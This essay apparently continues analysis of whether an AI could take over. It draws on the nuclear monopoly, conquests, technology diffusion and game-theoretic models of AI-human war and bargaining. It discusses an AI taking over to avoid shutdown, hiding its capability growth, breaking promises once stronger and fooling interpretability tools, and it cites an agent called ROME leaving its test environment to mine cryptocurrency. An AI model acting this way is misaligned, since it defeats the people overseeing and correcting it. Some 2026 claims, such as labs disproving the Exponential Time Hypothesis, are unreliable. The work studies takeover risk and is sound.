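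In May 1949 a committee of American officers considered a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the country surrender. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and gone on fighting. Its army could also have occupied much of Western Europe in response, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

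Some people still wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, but leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful national ideal.

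The debate over attacking the Soviet Union continued after its first nuclear test. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the main argument for attacking, that America's effective superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink. John von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union without waiting even a day. He was brilliant and the government listened to his advice on weapons, but he had no authority to start a war.

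The monopoly didn't bring much influence either. Some historians have argued that President Truman bombed Japan partly to impress the Soviet Union, a view that American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes as overstated. If that was one of his aims, he had little success. Soviet leaders rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and in June 1948 they blockaded West Berlin. They could reasonably doubt that the United States would respond to a blockade with a nuclear attack.

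American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Anyone who believed this had less reason to see a preventive war as urgent.

### Would the same things restrain an AI?

An AI that needed to build machines would have to wait for factories, as the United States had to wait for plutonium to make more bombs. But an AI that had learned to break into one network could run as many copies of itself as it had chips for, whereas each bomb needed its own plutonium core. A small lead in software could therefore become large much sooner than a small lead in bombs.

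The threat to Western Europe restrained the United States because Americans cared what happened there. An AI would be similarly restrained only if others could damage something it needed or valued. This might be true early on, when it depended on a few data centres, and much less true once it had spread.

Occupying a defeated country takes many people. American leaders would have needed millions of soldiers, who had just spent years at war and whose families could vote. An AI would face the same shortage of people until it had enough robots.

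Scruples are the hardest part of the nuclear case to apply to AI. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, describes how Americans valued atomic bombs as a cheap way to keep order but also associated them with unprovoked surprise attacks, which were at odds with their constitutional and military traditions. If a government controlled an AI, the government's scruples would matter in the same way, and some governments have fewer than others. If the AI acted on its own, this kind of restraint would depend on whether its developers had managed to give it scruples.

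The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a lead of a few years doesn't automatically give a country control of the world. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be decisive, and the United States had a four-year lead on the most powerful weapon ever made. He could fairly reply that a few dozen bombs gave it much less power than superintelligence would. The American example is also weak evidence about what a leader with more bombs and no objection to using them could do.

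### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he simply picked the most impressive conquests. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a third such story from around the same time, and after about 20 minutes of searching he found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. This was a sensible test, and the result suggests that something unusual was happening in Spain and Portugal. But he searched only for conquerors who had succeeded, so the result doesn't show how many failed.

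Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Elsewhere he argues that there were few other empires to fail against. There were more failures than this suggests, and some had causes other than hunger.

In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán. Maya warriors killed about half of them, and Spain did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Portuguese ships fought the Chinese navy in 1521 and 1522 and lost both times. Pizarro made two unsuccessful expeditions before he conquered the Inca Empire.

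Pánfilo de Narváez is an especially useful example because he had the same background and weapons as Cortés. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent him to Mexico to arrest Cortés, with about twice as many men. Cortés defeated him and recruited most of his soldiers. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, only four of whom reached Mexico. Florida had no great empire, so he had no emperor to take hostage and no resentful subjects to lead.

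Failed conquests can also teach the defenders. In Chile, a young Mapuche called Lautaro spent years as a servant of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and learned how his cavalry fought. He escaped and taught his people how to beat it, and in 1553 they defeated and killed Valdivia. The Mapuche kept most of their land for another three centuries. If early attempts by AI systems to gain power fail, people may learn from them too, but an AI could also learn from them and pass the lessons to its copies.

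Any one of Kokotajlo's three cases is enough to refute the claim that a small force can never defeat a large empire, however many other expeditions failed. To estimate how likely such a victory is, we need to count the failures as well. Three successes in six attempts would be a rate of 50 per cent, and three in 60 would be 5 per cent. To estimate the rate properly, we would have to list every expedition of a few hundred men before checking how each one ended, but many of those that failed left nobody to record them.

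The belief in balancing has a similar weakness. Kaufman and colleagues point out that scholars developed the theory mainly to explain modern Europe, where no state conquered the rest. A Chinese scholar writing in 220 BC, who knew local history equally well, might have concluded that one state always does.

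## Do technological leads last? Evidence from firms and economies

A leader can lose its lead even if nobody tries to stop it, because others copy its inventions. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether this would happen with AI. Yudkowsky thought a single project might outgrow the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected that many people and firms would contribute to AI and borrow from one another, so no project would get far ahead.

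### The 2008 debate

People have always used their best tools to make better ones, and Hanson compared self-improving AI with earlier inventions of this kind, such as Douglas Engelbart's computer mouse. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He complained that anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category has nearly settled the question.

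His own argument was that people have improved their tools while their brains barely changed, but an AI that redesigned itself would also improve the designer, creating a feedback loop. He concluded in *Hard Takeoff* that such a process should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. A reader objected that the essay's equation, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, gives smooth growth for any positive value of *m*. Whether that growth takes days or decades depends on *m*, which nobody had estimated.

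Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains from explosive growth would stay in one place, since growth that everyone shared would not produce a single winner. He pointed out that a programmer in 2008 could get raw data from others but could hardly ever buy ready-made learning. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An AI could therefore improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with a different design.

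Hanson thought AI systems would get better mainly by accumulating many useful details, which developers could trade. He thought one project could pull far ahead of the others only if it found a long series of powerful insights into the overall design of minds. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2^20), and he thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world. In his experience, AI researchers mostly rearranged a few old designs.

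In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that no academic field advances mainly in big jumps, judging by how often its papers are cited. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a similar argument from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design faster chips, which go into better computers that help design the next chips, yet its growth slowed as the company got bigger. This shows that feedback doesn't always lead to explosive growth, but people did much of the work at Intel, and Yudkowsky was asking what would happen without them.

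Developments since then have favoured Hanson on sharing and Yudkowsky on generality. Developers now routinely download trained models and adapt them, so what a model has learned has become one of the easiest things in AI to copy. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could match people at something like biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs, and today the same models write software and prove theorems. When a small team's Go program made a big jump, Hanson argued in *How Different AGI Software* that a program with such a narrow range of abilities was no clear exception to the usual pattern in software. That argument doesn't apply to today's general models. Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

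### What inventors keep, and how inventions spread

Firms usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices. By his estimates, innovators capture about 7 per cent of the benefit at first, and this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up. After five years it is about 2.3 per cent (7 × 0.8^5).

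That is good evidence against the idea that inventing something valuable makes the inventor dominant. But Nordhaus studied firms that sold what they made and had competitors. A company that kept its best AI for its own use would not pass the benefit on to customers. His figure is also an average across the economy, so it is weak evidence about the rare firm that controls something everyone needs.

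Inventions have taken much longer to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

A country can also have a technology without getting much from it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* gives the example of Mali, where income per person fell from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today, even though steam engines and telephones both reached the country. So even if every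 country could download the same AI, those with the chips, electricity and skilled workers to use it might pull further ahead.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain had the largest industrial lead of the nineteenth century. Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982) estimates that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 20 per cent in 1860, when it had little more than 2 per cent of the world's people. The share peaked at about 23 per cent around 1880.

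This lead gave Britain a great deal of power over countries without modern industry. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, it defeated China, whose economy was several times larger, partly by sending steam-powered gunboats up China's rivers. By the early twentieth century the British Empire held nearly a quarter of the world's people. But Britain had much less power over states that were also industrialising. In 1864 it did not intervene when Prussia and Austria took two duchies from Denmark, although its prime minister had hinted that Denmark would not fight alone.

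Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its machines. The law forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither rule worked very well. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorized the designs, and soon had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island.

The United States and Germany overtook Britain because they were larger and because they improved on what they copied. Copying alone would only have let them catch up. In the 1870s two British cousins invented a way to make good steel from ore containing phosphorus, a method that suited Germany's ore particularly well. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain. Bairoch estimates that by then Britain's share of world manufacturing had fallen to 14 per cent and the American share had reached 32 per cent.

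This supports Hanson's view that leads erode, but the erosion came too late for many people. India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to less than 2 per cent in 1900. Britain's lead had given it control of territory, including India. The United States overtook Britain as a manufacturer before 1900, but India did not become independent until 1947.

### When does a faster grower overtake?

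Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as arguing that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. The arithmetic is right, but catching up can take a long time. For example, a large actor could produce 99 per cent of the world's output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while a small one produces 1 per cent and grows by 30 per cent. The small actor gains on the large one by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, each year, so closing the 99-fold gap takes ln(99)/ln(1.3/1.1), or about 27.5 years.

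Now suppose the large actor copies enough to halve the difference in growth rates. It then grows by 20 per cent a year, and the small actor takes 57 years to overtake it.

Imitators often copy an invention in full, but only after a delay. If, after a delay of *L* years, the large actor can use everything the small one has learned, the small actor can gain on it by at most a factor of 1.3^*L*, because that is how much the small actor grows during the delay.

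| What the large actor copies | When the small actor overtakes | Small actor's highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 27.5 years | Approaches 100% |
| Enough to halve the growth gap | After 57 years | Approaches 100% |
| Everything, after 20 years | After 27.5 years | 66% |
| Everything, after 10 years | Never | 12% |
| Everything, after 1 year | Never | 1.3% |

At these growth rates, the small actor overtakes only if the delay is longer than about 17.5 years. With a six-month delay, it would have to grow 99-fold in those six months, or about 9,800-fold a year. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs either extremely fast growth or gains that nobody else can copy for a long time.

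Copying could be less effective than this if the large actor lacks the equipment to use what it copies, as Mali's experience suggests. It could also be less effective if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, which would help whoever is already ahead.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores the second possibility. In an economy where robots build more robots, the growth rate may rise with size. Forethought illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, then by the time the smaller one has grown by a third, the larger one has doubled and is three times as large as the smaller one. When the smaller one has grown by two-thirds, the larger one is six times as large.

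But countries trade, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. Other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a country would first need to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. It writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

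The comparison depends heavily on the starting date. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) puts Britain's share of world output at about 1 per cent in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, so an eightfold rise has to include two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 to 1870, the ratio of British output to everyone else's roughly tripled. The same ratio for the United States is now one to three. If it tripled, the United States would have only about half of world output, which is at the threshold.

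Forethought considers copying the best objection to its argument. If an American company sold a German manufacturer access to its AI, the AI would tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, the United States would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make. Forethought therefore expects one country to outgrow the world only if it makes a determined effort to stop copying. It thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies extending today's restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

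A single company would find this much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would have to double its stock nine times to overtake the rest of the world. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, that would mean doubling every month. Forethought originally thought this unlikely because it expected a doubling to take about a year. It later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the AI had first improved its own software very quickly.

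*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated a leading and a following group of countries thousands of times. The gap between them eventually closed in only about 20 per cent of runs. The leading group was at least 100 times richer than the following group within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending mainly on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

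We shouldn't read these figures as probabilities, because Sytsma chose the strength of AI's self-improvement at random from a wide range. In about 62 per cent of that range, a technological lead reinforces itself, and runs from that part of the range account for 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. In the other 4 per cent, the gap grew even though rivals kept copying. In nearly all of these cases, the leader spent its extra income on computing hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, and learned from running the AI how to improve it.

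### AI developers in 2026

AI currently spreads much faster than spinning machines did. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the best downloadable models are Chinese and are still only months behind the best public American models, which is strong evidence for diffusion.

One reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Its contribution is uncertain. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official says the US government considers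 distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. This kind of copying is hard to prevent because customers who buy access to a model can use its outputs to train their own.

Computing hardware favours concentration because data centres can't be copied as software can. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran the same model, the American one could run about 14 times as many copies. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

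Unreleased models also favour concentration. According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so the seven-month lag may understate the real gap. Some employees are debating whether to keep future models internal for safety, which would also prevent distillation. But a company that did this would lose revenue from selling those models, and it needs money for chips.

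A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that other leaks would stop too. Once AIs had replaced human researchers, no person would know the important secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or hire away. This seems plausible for research methods but less convincing for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

For now, a small group of companies seems to share the lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found weaknesses in today's cryptography.

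A lag of a few months could matter much more if progress sped up. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI software now improves enough about every six months to match a doubling of computing power, and that automating AI research might cut this to one or two months. At today's pace, a developer seven months behind is in the same position as one with about 2.2 times less computing power (2^(7/6)). The same lag would equal a gap of about 11 times if the doubling took two months, and 128 times if it took one. Followers could avoid this larger gap only if AI sped up copying as much as it sped up invention.

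Copying between developers also doesn't help human brains keep up. In 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that they won't leave people behind. He compared people in an economy of AIs to a country that can't adopt any of the new technology. He thought AIs that far ahead could easily agree to cut people out. Hanson replied that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily get rid of people without putting those institutions at risk.

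## Would a powerful AI find conflict worth its cost?

Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky is one version of a broader argument that even an AI strong enough to defeat humanity might do better by leaving people alone. A supermarket chain could probably ruin a village bakery, for example, but it might make more money by selling the bakery's bread, or it might never notice the bakery.

### Trading, avoiding and ignoring

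Species with conflicting aims usually settle into one of three kinds of equilibrium, and rarely fight until one of them is gone. In mutualism, both sides gain from the relationship. Honeybees sting, but they also pollinate crops, so people build them hives instead of trying to wipe them out. In avoidance, keeping away is easier than fighting. A diver who sees a jellyfish swims around it, and hardly anyone wants to rid the sea of jellyfish. In indifference, the stronger side ignores the weaker one, as most people ignore plankton.

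Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could hire people to look for it instead of building robots. People can't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, because ants wouldn't understand the offer, but an AI could make people an offer in plain English. If the AI needed electricity, it might build its own power stations to avoid a fight over ours. If it only wanted to master Go, people might hardly notice it.

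This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an AI able to win a fight would start one. The stronger argument, that catastrophe is unlikely because peaceful relations are so much more common in nature, depends on which relations we count. Suppose 980 of 1,000 species live where people never go, and the other 20 live on land that people want to farm. If 10 of those 20 die out, the extinction rate is 1 per cent among all the species but 50 per cent among those in people's way. People occupy most of the world's good farmland and use nearly all its electricity, so if an AI wanted a lot of land or energy, we would be more like the 20 species than the 980.

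Humans have also killed off animals they were indifferent to. The baiji was a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze river. A survey in 2006 found none left, largely because so many had died in nets and on hooks set for fish. Fishermen a few centuries earlier presumably cared no more about the baiji, but fewer of them fished the river. Similarly, an indifferent AI could be harmless while it ran in one data centre but deadly once it needed a continent for its power stations.

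Mutualism isn't always pleasant for the weaker side. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people find them useful, but farmers typically slaughter the ones they raise for meat within a couple of months. An AI that found people useful would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but not necessarily to let them live as they wanted.

### How much a peaceful deal would leave people

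War destroys things that both sides want, so they could usually both do better by agreeing on a division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out which divisions two states would both prefer to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same kind of model to AI and humans.

Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs the AI c_A and humans c_H. The AI expects to get *p* − c_A by fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. Humans expect 1 − *p* − c_H, so they will accept any deal that gives the AI no more than *p* + c_H. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share, *x*, is in this range:

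*p* − c_A < *x* < *p* + c_H

For example, suppose *p* is 0.6 and war reduces each side's expected share by 0.1. The AI then expects 0.5 from fighting and humans expect 0.3, which adds up to 0.8 because war destroys the other 0.2. Both sides would do better with any deal that gave the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting.

Now let *p* be 0.99 and let war cost each side only 0.01. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it has to give the AI between 0.98 and 1, which leaves humans with at most 0.02. The costs of war determine how wide the range of possible deals is, and the range shifts toward the AI as its odds of victory rise. Showing that war is wasteful therefore doesn't show that people would do well out of peace.

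Humans could get at most 2 per cent in this example. That might still be generous, because if AI made the world economy 100 times larger, 2 per cent of it would be twice as much as people have now. But the AI could push the human share down to almost nothing before humans would gain by fighting.

Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of what the winner gets. An AI that had little use for anything people own would therefore have a high c_A even in an easy war. If c_A were 0.5 in the second example, the AI would prefer peace to war even with a share of only 0.49. This is how the model represents avoidance and indifference, which depend on what the AI wants as well as on how strong it is.

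Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power. He thinks models of conflict like his don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon's result assumes that both sides agree on the odds of victory, that they can divide the resources in any proportion, and that neither likes to gamble. Any of these assumptions could be false.

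Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, while humans put its chance at 50 per cent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, the AI demands at least 70 per cent and humans offer at most 60 per cent, so they can't reach a deal. In general, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of what is at stake.

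Talking may not resolve the disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and that Japan might have ruined its chances by explaining how it planned to win. An AI that could shut down a country's power grid would be in a similar position. It could prove this by revealing the flaw it planned to use, but engineers would then fix it.

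Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between AI and humans. We can infer very little about who would win a war from scores on a multiple-choice test, and no war of this kind has ever happened. He also thinks many people will assume that AI cannot disobey, and so will see no need to bargain with it.

An AI's goal might also make it willing to gamble. Suppose it wants to build a machine that would take 90 per cent of the world's resources and would be useless if unfinished. With *p* at 0.6 and costs of 0.1, humans will give up at most 0.7, which is worth nothing to this AI, so it prefers to fight. An AI that hated risk would be much easier to satisfy, because it would accept a smaller share to avoid the chance of losing everything.

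Another danger is that each side might gain by attacking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose the AI would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 45 per cent of the time if humans did, and that fighting would make each side lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake. The AI will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 65 per cent of the stakes, and humans will keep it only if the AI gets no more than 55 per cent, so no division satisfies both.

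Fearon doubts that a large advantage from attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but he finds no sign that they thought this made war inevitable. He thinks such an advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. But people might be able to switch an AI off in seconds, which would make attacking first matter more for the AI than it did for the armies of 1914.

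### Promises that a stronger AI might not keep

An AI that is getting stronger creates a problem even if everyone agrees on the odds of winning a war. Suppose there are two periods, with resources worth 1 to divide in each, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90 per cent chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets the resources in both.

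If humans fight immediately, they expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most 1 in the first period, which is everything available. In the second period the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will not accept less, and humans get at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they do better by fighting.

Both sides would do better with a binding agreement than with this war. The AI expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting. If it could bind itself to leave humans 0.4 in the second period, humans would get 1.4 over the two periods and the AI would get 0.6. But the AI would gain by breaking this promise once it was strong enough, and humans know that. Fearon observes that a declining side may start a war like this even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept.

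Fighting could mean switching the AI off while people still can. If they could do that easily and reliably, the early war might be over in minutes. But an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide how quickly it was improving, and hiding it would make it harder for the two sides to agree on the odds of winning.

If the AI's chance of winning grew more slowly and was still below 80 per cent in the second period, peace could be worth more than 1.3 to humans, so a deal would at least be possible. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. He also warns that some compromises would themselves change the balance of power, since an AI would be weaker in the next negotiation if it had accepted an off-switch and stronger if it had won the right to improve itself.

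An AI might be better than a government at making binding commitments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions training an AI further to change its goals, and using tools to examine its internal workings and verify its commitments. A president can't guarantee the next president's behavior in a similar way. But people would have to trust the tools, and an AI much more capable than people might know how to fool those tools. People also couldn't offer the AI a similar guarantee.

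### When would taking over pay?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI that cared only about its own task would gain by taking over. The AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step and values each later step at 99 per cent of the one before. While it cooperates, there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that humans will shut it down for good. The total it expects from cooperating is

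1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

If the AI takes over instead, it incurs a one-off cost *C* and earns nothing in the first step, but after that nobody can shut it down. Taking over is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − *C*, or 99 − *C*. It is therefore better than cooperating if *C* is less than 48.75, which is nearly as much as the AI could expect to earn by cooperating. A less patient AI, which values each step at 90 per cent of the one before and faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, would take over only if *C* were below about 3.74.

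Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible with an AI that would lose nothing by taking over. If humans understand its incentives, they will try to shut it down before it takes over, and it will expect them to. Peace can last if the AI would lose by taking over, for example because its goals count harming people as a very large loss.

In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which favours conflict. If a failed attempt instead led to permanent shutdown, the AI would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success (50.25/99) for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt cost nothing. If it cost 20, the AI would need a 71 per cent chance. People could therefore deter this AI without being sure of defeating it.

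Making shutdown rarer would also give the AI less reason to take over. If the risk of shutdown at each step were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, cooperating would be worth about 91 to the AI, and taking over would be the better choice only if the AI lost less than about 8 in the process. But people might then be too slow to shut down an AI that was doing harm.

Saklakov also assumes that the AI earns the same reward at each step after taking over as before, so it gains only safety from shutdown. This may make conflict look less attractive than it would be. If controlling the world's resources doubled its reward, the AI would take over at any cost below 98, even if humans never intended to shut it down.

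Humans in this model can only trust the AI or try to shut it down, but in Fearon's model they could also make it an offer. If taking over involved a loss of 10 for the AI, leaving it with a payoff of 89, humans could match that payoff by raising its reward for cooperating from 1 to about 1.77 at each step. The AI would still need a reason to believe that they would keep providing the higher reward.

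### Enforceable rights for AIs

Laws could provide such a reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights, even though they aren't human and pursue their own aims. Under current law, an AI is somebody's property. If a person promised an AI computing time in return for its work, no court would enforce the promise, and the AI's owner could take the computing time or delete the AI.

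Salib and Goldstein's model gives each side these payoffs:

| What the sides do | Payoffs without rights | Payoffs with rights and lasting trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |

If the AI has no rights, it and humans each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack would be useless too, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it.

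But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein think such deals would work better than giving AIs a right not to be deleted. People would always be tempted to take that right away because it would benefit AIs at people's expense, whereas ending trade would hurt both sides.

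The proposal makes peace possible but not certain. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 to each side, either side would do better to attack if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade were worth 10,000, the threshold would be about 83 per cent. More valuable trade makes peace less fragile, but each side still has to trust the other to some extent.

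The sides must also expect trade to last. If each deal had a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, there would be 1,000 deals on average, worth only 3,000 to each side, so they would do better by attacking. An AI could make 1,667 small deals very quickly, but each might be worth very little compared with everything it could seize.

The payoff from attacking is fixed in this model, but it would probably rise as an AI got stronger. An AI could use its new rights to buy more computing power, trade peacefully for years, and attack when it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein largely set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Their proposal might help before such an AI exists, but a court can't protect people from an AI that no longer needs to obey it.

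### Comparative advantage and the case of horses

Trade can prevent conflict only if people have something to offer. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows how they might, even if AI is better at everything.

Suppose an AI that controls a robot can write 100 reports or carry out 20 building inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or carry out two inspections. The AI is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to do an inspection, the AI could write five reports, while the person could write only half of one. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person two reports for each inspection. In an hour, the person carries out two inspections and gets four reports instead of writing one. The AI saves the six minutes those inspections would have taken it, writes ten reports in that time, and keeps six after giving the person four.

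Under the theory, both sides can always gain from a trade like this, apart from the cost of arranging it, but the person may not earn enough to live on. The AI can do an hour of the person's work in six minutes, so it would never pay more for that hour than six minutes of its own work costs. If an hour of the AI and its robot costs $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. They would still be better off working for 10 cents than writing a report worth one cent, but they couldn't buy enough food.

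Salib and Goldstein expect people to be able to sell their labor for longer than many assume, because an AI's time may become too valuable to use on simple jobs. In the example, if chips were so scarce that an hour of the AI's time was worth $1,000, the person could earn up to $100 an hour. Wages would therefore depend largely on how quickly companies, or the machines themselves, could build more chips and robots. If a new copy of the AI cost very little, its time would not stay valuable for long.

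Horses show how this can go wrong. They could still pull carts and ploughs after engines arrived, and their work was always worth buying at some price. But for most horses, that price fell below the cost of feeding and stabling them. Owners bred fewer of them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell, without any conflict, from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

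Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Someone whose work was worth only 10 cents an hour could still live comfortably on rent, dividends or a state pension, as many people who don't work do today. But they could do so only while AIs, or whoever controlled them, respected people's property and laws. Comparative advantage gives them little reason to, because it shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that trading is better than taking. An AI that gained a few cents an hour from a person's work might gain much more by covering that person's land with solar panels.

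## How much power a catastrophe requires

An AI could choose between trading with people and taking what they own only if it were strong enough to take it. Dean Ball thinks no AI will be strong enough to take over the world. He argues that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, would fail even without any safeguards against it. It would need to acquire capital, work through systems too complex to predict, discover things that people deliberately keep secret, and get past many procedures that involve human checks. He is confident that AI is highly unlikely to destroy humanity because of these obstacles combined, not because of any single one.

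Combining obstacles adds less protection than it seems to, because one success can remove several of them. For example, an AI that bribed the night manager of a chip factory would both get secrets and weaken oversight.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* answers Ball obstacle by obstacle. On capital, it cites ROME, an AI agent that researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training. ROME got out of its test environment and used idle processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to. On secrets, it cites nine engineers at TSMC, Ball's own example, who took more than 1,000 photographs of confidential plans for advanced chips. Neither case gets an AI very far, because a takeover would require much more than some stolen processor time, and photographs don't capture what a team knows only collectively. But Ball's argument needs these obstacles to stop something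 far more capable than ROME or the nine engineers.

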